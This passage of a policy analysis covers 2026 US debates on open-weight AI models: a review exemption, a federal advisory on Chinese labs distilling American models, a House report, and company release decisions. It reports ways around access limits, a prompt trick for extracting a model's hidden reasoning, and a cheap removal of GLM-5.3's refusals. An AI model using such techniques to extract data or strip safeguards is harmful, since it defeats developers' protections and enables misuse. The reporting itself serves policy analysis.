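A rough calculation shows the size of the mismatch. The expected benefit of a review is

*p* × *d* × *h* × *m*

where *p* is the chance that the model has a serious problem its developer missed, *d* is the chance that the testers find it and the developer acts on it, *h* is the harm the problem would do each month, and *m* is the number of months it would otherwise last. Take *p* as 10 per cent, *d* as 50 per cent and *h* as 100 units, all invented. If the company sells the model as a closed service, it might notice and fix the problem in half a month, so the review is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 × 0.5 = 2.5 units. If it publishes the weights, the extra harm lasts until hospitals replace the program or a rival publishes an equally capable model. Chinese labs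 were four to seven months behind, so take five months. The same review is now worth 25 units, ten times as much.

The result depends heavily on *d*. A closed developer can act on a bad finding by adding a filter. An open developer has to retrain the model in a way that strangers cannot easily undo, delay the release, or not publish, and under a voluntary scheme it may do none of these. If *d* were only 5 per cent for the open release, the two reviews would be worth the same. Anyone who believes companies would ignore an inconvenient finding should therefore expect little from extending the voluntary framework, and has an argument for a mandatory one, which Trump has ruled out.

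Delay is also worse for an open model. If Chinese developers would match it in four to seven months, a 30-day review uses up between a seventh and a quarter of its lead. Most of this loss disappears if testing happens while the company already sells access to the model. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Both are Chinese companies outside Washington's authority, so it is hard to argue that American companies could not manage a short wait before publication.

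The wording of the exemption also makes coverage depend on what a developer says it plans to do with a model, because even an open-weight model is still closed when a pre-release review takes place. A developer could decline a review by announcing plans to publish the weights, then change its mind and sell the model as a service.

A rule based on a model's ability alone, which is roughly what *WIRED* described, would avoid this. It would also spare nearly all of the small developers that supporters of the exemption want to protect, because a university lab or a start-up adapting someone else's weights is very unlikely to produce a model that leads the world in hacking. Few American companies have the money to build an open model that good, and two of the most likely to do so, Nvidia and Meta, were already part of the discussions on 4 August.

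## September to December 2026: the distillation advisory and the House report

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios of the White House had accused Chinese labs of copying American models, but they published little evidence. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusation at length in a joint advisory, AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six companies and the American models each had targeted. Ten weeks later, two House committees used the advisory to argue that Washington should keep Chinese models out of federal work and build American replacements.

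### Six companies and their methods

The six companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, all of which publish open-weight models. The agencies wrote that they had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The American companies restrict access from China, so a lab there has to hide its identity. Some requests go through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that get around the restrictions and make the traffic hard to trace. Others go through cloud providers or aggregators, which offer many companies' models and strip out details about the user. Developers save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. If a provider blocks one route, software switches the traffic to another.

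Many of the requests are meant to extract a model's reasoning. Closed labs usually hide the reasoning a model produces before its answer, because a rival that trains on it can copy the method as well as the result. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes a workaround in which the user gets an answer and then asks the model to recount, as if imagining it, how it got there.

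| Company | Period | American models the agencies listed | Purpose or scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, from all four families | training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | since mid-2025 | 18, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | several Claude models and GPT-5 | Qwen's coding, customer-service dialogue and image creation |
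| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | M2's reasoning and coding |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | nine Claude and GPT models | Step 4's coding and work as an agent |
| Z.ai | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | billions of tokens |

### How good is the evidence?

The central charge, that Chinese labs broke American companies' terms on a large scale, is believable. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Anthropic reported in February that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a keen programmer could also reach, so the individual accounts may not have looked suspicious.

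The details are less convincing. The agencies did not explain how they knew which models DeepSeek and Moonshot had used, and some of the dates do not fit. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek had published R1 that January, before most of the listed models existed, so it could not have used them to train the version that shook the stock market. The agencies may have meant the updates to R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later in the year.

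Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to use. It also includes one Google image model twice, the second time under its nickname, Nano Banana.

The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, a claim disputed since July. It may be true, because a lab can add data in the last weeks of training. But the objection that Fable 5 came out too late to contribute much still applies, especially as Anthropic had switched it off for much of June.

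The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. They inferred this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data. Determining how much the models depend on that data would require comparing them with similar models trained without it, and nobody has published such a comparison.

They also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data obtained through distillation. The complaint is fair, though the figure left out much else and the data may have cost little. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, even 50 billion tokens would add only $2.5 million. A more serious omission is the cost of the research that American labs paid for and DeepSeek did not.

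### Advice to American companies

The agencies recommended three actions:

- Detect campaigns by watching for unusual patterns, such as a subscription with far more use than its price would suggest, or a new account that goes straight to its maximum.
- "Subtly alter" the answers to suspected distillers, so that training on them is less rewarding.
- Share information with cloud providers and aggregators, since a campaign spread over ten services can look ordinary to each of them.

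The second is the most contentious. Hsiao (2026) notes in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that when the companies were highly confident of abuse, they would make the changes without telling the user. The Next Web objects that every mistake leaves an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to find out.

A detector could easily flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose a company has a million accounts and 100 of them belong to distillers. If its detector catches 99 of these and wrongly flags only one honest account in a thousand, it flags about 1,000 honest customers, or about ten for every distiller caught. The company would need much better evidence than that before it degraded anyone's answers. The advisory also mentions that Chinese companies run quality checks to spot such countermeasures, so distillers may notice the altered answers sooner than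 honest customers would.

### The replies

None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Two weeks before President Xi's visit to the White House, China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

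The ministry was right about the technique, and the agencies also called it legitimate and useful. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from its larger ones. Academics often distil companies' models too, and Toner said most people accept this as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor.

*The Distillation Panic* (bayesiansapien, 2026) summarises an essay from May in which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert rejects the phrase "distillation attacks". In Lambert's view, it confuses a standard training method with jailbreaking, false identities and broken terms of use. Lambert warned that this confusion was already contributing to bills and committee inquiries aimed at American companies that build on Chinese models.

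Toner's and Lambert's tests lead to different policies. If the wrong is using fake accounts, the remedy is better security and contract enforcement. If the wrong is using a rival's answers to compete with that rival, then a small American developer of open-weight models that does the same is also at fault, even with an honest account. American labs also have difficulty calling this theft because, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out, authors, artists and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

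None of the agencies' three recommendations limits what anyone may publish. But distillation can also leave the models that Chinese labs publish with weaker safeguards. Kratsios said in April that distillation campaigns can strip away guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### The White House Accord and the bills

On 29 September a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January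 2027.

The announced terms apply to companies and include no separate track for open weights. Meta and Nvidia, which publish weights, have the same deadlines as Anthropic, which does not. In this respect the Accord reaches further than the August framework. Nvidia's open models reportedly fall outside the government's pre-release review, but Nvidia will have an outside auditor.

How useful the auditors are for open models depends on the January standards. A good standard for open-weight developers would require tests on a copy of the model with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. Standards written for closed services might mainly cover account monitoring and incident response, which matter much less once the weights are public.

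The bills in Congress could also affect open and closed models unequally, even where they set the same rules for both. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. If the test applied to both kinds of model, a court could order a closed developer to withdraw a model at any time, but an order against an open-weight model would have to come before publication. At that point, officials would need to prove an imminent danger from a model that hardly anyone outside the company had used.

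### The House investigation

The House had been examining Chinese models for seven months before its November report. John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint inquiry on 29 April. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) listed DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax as developers of concern. The chairmen wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. In July they also wrote to DoorDash, the food-delivery company. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes their letter, in which they conceded that companies may choose such models for their abilities, lower cost and flexibility.

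Staff collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from the three companies and were briefed by them. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, staff also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and held closed roundtables with agencies, industry and academics. The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the case studies can show how a business comes to depend on a Chinese model but not how many businesses do.

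Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

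Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), based on roughly the first 20 of the House report's 50 pages, found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

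### Five findings

The committees' first finding was that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. They put the Chinese share of downloads from the leading repository at 41 per cent over the past year. A year earlier, the study by MIT and Hugging Face had put the share for new Chinese models at 17 per cent, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. It is easier to establish that use is hard to track, because sales figures don't include companies that use the models without paying the developer.

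The committees' second finding is that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance explain the demand, and that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. In the latest independent ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. This is probably their best-supported finding, since it fits CAISI's tests and the companies' own explanations.

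The third finding attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models. Here the committees went further than the agencies they relied on. The agencies' advisory described the Chinese government as likely aware of what companies were doing, while the chairmen wrote in their foreword that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap." The chairmen added that American firms help by selling labelled training data to Chinese labs. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees took their estimate of this trade, about $500 million a year, from *Forbes* and did not confirm it.

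The report's fourth finding is that open weights are a deliberate strategy to make the world depend on China, and that the "monetization phase" has begun. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees also pointed to state investors, subsidised computing and heavy losses. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

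Luong, writing for another congressional body, also found that China had gone "all in" on openness, with wide adoption leading to improvements and then to more adoption. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, however, Chinese labs turned to open-weight models as they scrambled to respond to ChatGPT, and many initially built on Meta's Llama. Beijing may have taken up a practice that companies began for their own reasons, and the quotations in the House report are evidence of what it now wants from open models.

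The fifth finding is that the risks are growing. The committees cited the September assessments of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and an estimate that somebody had cut its refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for $4,400. That is more than researchers paid to do the same to Llama 2, but a small criminal group could still afford it. The committees also cited public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn had used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

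The committees also found Chinese military tenders for DeepSeek and other models, some from families that American companies use. The tenders are weak evidence of risk to those companies, because armies routinely buy ordinary commercial software and an order from the Chinese military does not change the copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers. They are better evidence for tighter chip controls, because they show that the Chinese military benefits when Chinese labs improve.

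### Build, trace, defend, punish, agree

The committees grouped their 12 recommendations under five headings. The first, "Build the American Alternative", mainly proposes a national effort to develop open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, had already warned that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models might be losing ground to cheaper open ones. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, praised the committees for identifying the same weakness. Yet the report gives this heading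 about one page, compared with about five for threat information and defences.

In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights, which would protect developers from liability if they met conditions set in advance. This could help American developers without much public money, and it would settle some of the uncertainty over liability for modified models. Whether it was good policy would depend on the conditions. If Congress protected only developers that had tested a model with its safeguards removed, it would encourage testing that developers are not asked to do under the August framework. Very easy conditions would mostly remove a reason to be careful.

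Under the second heading, "Know What Is Running", the committees want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which is a list of the models inside a product. A Cursor customer would see that Composer 2 started as a Moonshot model. This approach depends on suppliers telling the truth, but it avoids having to decide how much American training turns a Chinese model into an American one, since the supplier only has to disclose the original model.

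The committees proposed barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The ban resembles the contractor rule that Senator Cotton proposed in July, but it would also cover parts of industries such as power and water. It raises the same problem of classification, because someone would have to decide whether Composer 2 counts as Chinese-developed.

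The remaining headings are sharing threat information and strengthening defences, imposing costs on illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. Lawyers writing for Just Security have suggested imposing these costs in stages, beginning with existing powers such as the Entity List and a sanctions order, and adding two lists of companies tied to the Chinese military, one of which limits American investment. These measures would hurt a Chinese company with American investors or suppliers, but the models it had already published would stay available.

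### Is this another Huawei?

The chairmen built their foreword around a comparison with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the two companies' products threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

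The comparison fits how companies adopt Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash chose them for the same reasons that rural carriers chose Huawei, and Montgomery expects companies to keep putting cost ahead of security. Models are also harder to trace than cell towers, because a developer can download a model, retrain it, rename it and build it into another product, as Anysphere did.

The comparison with telecoms equipment fits less well once the product is installed. A telecoms network needs its manufacturer's updates and parts, and the manufacturer may keep access for maintenance. Airbnb's copy of Qwen is a set of files on American servers that can run without a connection to Alibaba. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. The remaining danger is anything harmful the developer trained into the model, such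 as bias, a tendency to write insecure code or a back door.

Models are also much easier to remove than equipment mounted on towers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Because the threshold was $5,000, some of its 25 model families may be used very little. Finding a substitute is harder, because American closed models may cost more and American open ones are weaker.

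Beijing's leverage is also weaker, since it can withhold or charge for only future models. That would put pressure on companies that want to stay current, but not on a company content with last year's customer-service assistant.

The Huawei precedent therefore gives good support for a bill of materials, which is cheap now and would be expensive to reconstruct later. It also supports keeping untraceable models out of power grids and weapons software. It gives little support for purging models from ordinary business uses, which companies could mostly do later, in weeks or months, if someone found a serious flaw.

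### Chips, and Beijing's own controls

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, the day before the House report came out, may do more to slow Chinese open-weight models than anything the committees proposed. Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

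*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. A licence rule may not cut off access entirely, and labs that own more chips should be affected less. But the estimate suggests the rule could widen the gap between open and closed models and leave American users of Kimi with an older model for longer.

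China was also drafting controls. In July its commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options up to a ban on public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. That month Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the release of weights as capable as Kimi K3's, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that observers had been predicting a clampdown since R1, but the releases had continued.

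The draft of 16 October is milder than the July options. It covers 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters, but exempts anything already public through open-source releases or papers (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and apps. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

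American export law has the same exemption, but it also generally leaves companies free to publish. A Chinese lab with a model on the list would apparently need a licence first, even if a simplified one. If Beijing adopts the draft, the Chinese government, which gains most from open weights abroad, will have more formal control over the release of Chinese models than Washington has over American ones.

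### The position in early December

American companies may still publish weights, and private businesses may still run Chinese models. The restrictions on Chinese models apply mainly to government. The Pentagon bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and other agencies have blocked it on their own networks. Z.ai is on the Entity List. The November rule affects Chinese labs through their computing power.

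Official support for American open models still consists mostly of the 2025 Action Plan, some research funding and promises of more. The August framework, which exempts open models, is still secret. According to Bot Mutiny, the government argued in a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that it could withhold all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework.

On 2 December Dille reported that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they cut AI costs across many industries. Access matters to the companies that use models as well as to those that publish them, and most of the capable models that users could lose are Chinese. The appeal came less than two weeks after the House report, though the trade group may have planned it earlier.

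Congress was then considering adding stricter export controls on AI chips to the annual defence bill and was seeking Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Those controls would affect open-weight models only indirectly, by slowing the Chinese labs that publish them. The House committees' 12 recommendations were not attached to any comparable bill.

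Moolenaar and Garbarino, both Republicans, will lose their chairmanships in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Interest in the subject may continue, since the 2025 bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices had a sponsor from each party. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Any bill the old Congress has not passed by January, including the DeepSeek bill, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

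## How the contest with China changes what companies choose to release

The House committees want better American open-weight models, as the White House has since July 2025, but neither can make a company publish one. Each company weighs what it would gain against what it would lose, and the contest with China affects both. Chinese labs have released strong open-weight models, so an American company that does the same now gives up less than it once would have. American officials also treat open models as a national project, so a company that publishes one may hope for praise or favours. The Chinese releases probably influenced some American companies' decisions, while official encouragement seems mostly to have changed how companies word their announcements.

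### Reasons to publish and reasons to withhold

Companies earn nothing from a free download, so they need to benefit in other ways. Often the benefit is adoption, because developers who build on a model may later buy services from its maker or go to work there. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes how Llama gave Meta that kind of influence from 2023, though rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. Other companies sell products used to run free models. Nvidia makes chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026): "Free AI should be great for chips." Cloud companies rent out machines to run open weights, whoever trained them. A company may also want goodwill in Washington, or to avoid the government's review before release, which reportedly excludes open models.

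The biggest cost of releasing a model's weights is usually lost hosted revenue, the money customers pay to use the model on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer controls the price, because any company with servers can sell the same model. The Manhattan Institute points out that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The developer then competes with sellers who paid nothing for the training. Rivals can also imitate the model more easily, since they can generate as many answers as they like without opening an account. The developer may also worry about liability for what strangers do with altered copies, and about someone using the model to cause serious harm.

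A strong Chinese open model and official language about China push on these reasons differently:

| Reason | Effect of a strong Chinese open model | Effect of official language about China |
|---|---|---|
| Wider adoption | Harder to win, because developers already have a free model | Slightly easier, if allied governments prefer American models |
| Sales of chips or cloud | Higher, since Chinese models need hardware too | Little |
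| Official goodwill | None directly | Worth more |
| Lighter review | None directly | Valuable only for models near the frontier |
| Lost hosted revenue | Much smaller loss | Larger loss, if warnings drive customers away from Chinese models |
| Copying by rivals | Little to learn from a model no better than their own, much more from a better one | A bigger worry, because officials treat copying as a security matter |
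| Liability | Little | Little so far |
| Safety | Less added risk up to the Chinese level, no change above it | A bigger worry for the best models |

### A worked example

Let *R* be the hosted revenue, *s* the share of it that the company would lose by publishing, *G* the other gains from publishing and *F* the value of official favour. Publishing pays when

*G* + *F* > *s* × *R*

The figures in this example are invented. A company earns $100 million a year from hosting a model, and publishing its weights would bring in $20 million a year in other gains. If no open model is as good, many customers would switch to cheaper hosts of the same weights, and the company would lose 60 per cent of its hosted revenue. If a Chinese lab has already published an equally good model, customers who want a cheap alternative already have one. The remaining customers have other reasons to stay, so the company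 would lose only 15 per cent. The table gives the yearly result of publishing, in millions of dollars, with and without official favour worth $10 million.

| Situation | Hosted revenue lost | Other gains | Result | Result with official favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open model is as good | 60 | 20 | −40 | −30 |
| A Chinese open model is as good | 15 | 20 | +5 | +15 |
| As good, but official warnings drive many customers away from it | 35 | 20 | −15 | −5 |
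| As good, but American law bans it | 60 | 35 | −25 | −15 |

The company keeps the model closed in the first situation and publishes it in the second, with or without official favour. Official favour would change the decision only if the company stood to lose between 20 and 30 per cent of its hosted revenue.

The other gains could be smaller than the $20 million assumed in the example, because developers who have already built on Kimi or Qwen may not switch to a newcomer. If those gains fell to $12 million, publishing would lose $3 million without official favour and make $7 million with it. Official favour could therefore decide whether an American company publishes a model in a market that Chinese models already fill, which is roughly the position American companies were in by 2026.

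The last two rows show a problem for anyone who wants both fewer Chinese models and more American ones. Many of the customers who would leave in the second row are companies that refuse Chinese models because of their origin, so they have no cheap alternative until an American company publishes one. The more customers officials persuade to avoid Kimi, the more an American company loses by publishing a substitute. In the last row, a ban gives the company the open-weight market to itself and raises its other gains to $35 million, but it still does better by staying closed. Publishing would be the better choice if those gains rose above $60 million.

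That would explain why closed labs might welcome limits on Chinese models even if they never planned to publish anything. According to The Decoder, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the July dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

The exemption from review is worth little here because the review is voluntary. Even if a 30-day review delayed the whole launch, the company would lose about $8 million in sales, far less than the $40 million it would need to make up in the first row. A larger benefit could change the decision. Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, labs would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, and in return would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule once the models passed independent risk tests. If that protection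 were worth $50 million a year to the company, it would publish even where no open model was as good.

Without such a deal, a company that depends on revenue from hosting its models should keep each model closed while it is better than the best Chinese open models, and publish it at about the time a Chinese lab catches up. A company without that revenue should publish its best model, whatever Chinese labs do.

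### What the companies released

| Company | Date | Weights published | Kept closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | from February 2024 | Gemma, a family of small models | Gemini |
| OpenAI | 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss, about level with o4-mini | GPT-5, released two days later |
| Meta | 8 April 2026 | none | Muse Spark |
| Nvidia | June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | no comparable closed business |
| Meta | 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Muse Spark 1.2 |
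| Meta | 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Muse Wonder, released three days earlier |
| Anthropic | to December 2026 | none | every Claude model |

The prediction fits Meta's October release and OpenAI fairly well, but it does not fit Meta's closed release in April or Anthropic. Nvidia and Google are weaker tests because both would probably have published their models even without Chinese competition.

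### OpenAI

In March 2025, two months after R1 and four months before the Action Plan, OpenAI announced that it would release an open-weight model. Sam Altman intended to release the weights in mid-July, before the plan came out, but postponed them for more safety tests. The plan therefore cannot have caused the decision to release the model, though OpenAI knew in March that officials were writing the plan and had just sent them its suggestions.

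The model's capability also fits the prediction. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) put the larger version near the company's closed o4-mini, then less than four months old. DeepSeek's V3.1, published later in August 2025, beat gpt-oss on six of CAISI's eight benchmarks. So OpenAI gave away roughly what developers could already get from China, and sold GPT-5. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) noted that the company was "keeping its most valuable IP under wraps". OpenAI also told developers who wanted image input, built-in tools or easy integration that its hosted models "remain the best option". An open model that leaves customers with reasons to use the paid service costs the company less hosted revenue than a full substitute would.

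OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on safety, citing its test of a version retrained to do harm. A model could fail that test, and many stronger models would. But the test only limits what OpenAI might publish, and does not explain why the company wanted to publish anything.

The same day, OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presented the release as foreign policy. OpenAI argued that giving the models to other governments would help build the world's AI on "US-led rails" and give undecided countries a reason to choose "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". It wrote that it had designed the models "to align with US policy priorities". It did not name China, but Altman also described the models as made in the USA and shaped by democratic values, which heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* took as an allusion to Chinese ones. The foreign-policy language closely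 follows the Action Plan, but OpenAI decided to publish the models before the plan came out.

Fear of losing developers to DeepSeek would have been reason enough for OpenAI to release an open-weight model. So would embarrassment that, despite its name, the company had not published a language model's weights since GPT-2.

### Meta

Meta's behavior is the hardest to reconcile with the view that official encouragement affects what companies release. In July 2025 the Action Plan gave Meta nearly everything it had asked for. A week later, Mark Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence" suggesting that Meta would be selective about what it released openly, according to Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*.

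On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include open models. *Life After Llama* reported that the release worried developers who had built on Llama.

Events inside Meta better explain this retreat, since Chinese competition and the Action Plan both encouraged companies to release open weights. The Llama models had received a lukewarm response, and critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers. Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49 per cent stake in the data company Scale AI, hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang to lead a new lab, and then had a model it thought worth selling.

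Meta returned to open weights within weeks of the release of Kimi K3. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse Spark, under a permissive licence. It also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which had gone on sale five days earlier as the company's best model. Zuckerberg's accompanying essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, described even a two-month lead over competitors as "incredibly valuable".

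Meta then took about two months to release an open model. On 12 October it launched a better model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Three days later it published Muse Spark Open, apparently the promised 1.2 model, so Meta's best model in August was its second best by the time anyone could download it. Meta acknowledges that the open model falls short of Muse Wonder, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026). Wang said that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

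Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) claims a lead only among American models. A broader claim would have been risky, since the weights of Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were already public. In November the House committees reported that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones. If their ranking included Muse Spark Open, Meta released a model well below the level of the best Chinese ones.

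The timing of Meta's release fits less well. The software company Tenten gives Muse Spark 1.1, from July, a score of 53.2 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and version 1.2 about 56.8. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was already public, scored 53.9, probably on the same index. By the logic of the worked example, Meta should have opened version 1.1 in July, but it waited until October and opened a later version. A company may need time to prepare a release and run safety tests, but the threat of a Chinese rival did not automatically lead Meta to open its model.

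Meta also took a middle course between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. It released Muse Spark Open under a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets "many developers" use it for free, so some commercial users presumably have to pay or negotiate. The model also received extra safety training, according to Chen (2026) in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Charging the largest users lets a company keep part of the revenue it would otherwise lose, and some Chinese labs have started to do so.

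Meta has commercial reasons to release open weights. *Meta Sparks A Price War* observes that Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can subsidise its models, which labs that depend on fees cannot do. Zuckerberg had complained that other labs charged very high margins. Free weights from Meta push those margins down, which hurts OpenAI and Anthropic much more than Meta. Nolan adds that Meta's recent models had trailed its rivals', and that openness gave it a way to stand out and a political argument for government support.

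In his essay, Zuckerberg used the contest with China to argue for several policies Meta wants. He asked officials to ease limits on training data, which he thought gave foreign labs an advantage, and to protect distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta would gain from that rule because it trails the labs it would be learning from. He also wanted to keep export controls on chips. Nvidia, which signed the same industry letter in July in the name of American leadership, has the opposite interest because it would like to sell more chips.

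Zuckerberg said the most dangerous scenario would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta sells access to Muse Wonder, a closed model, so it has not done what he warned against, but his essay's case for distributing power widely would be stronger if Meta released the weights.

European law might explain part of the timing. Kitson connects the release to the EU's AI Act, which exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties if they pose no systemic risk. The exemption could matter for Glimmer, but it is a poor explanation for Muse Spark Open, whose licence restricts commercial use and whose size makes a finding of systemic risk more likely.

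### Nvidia, Google and the newcomers

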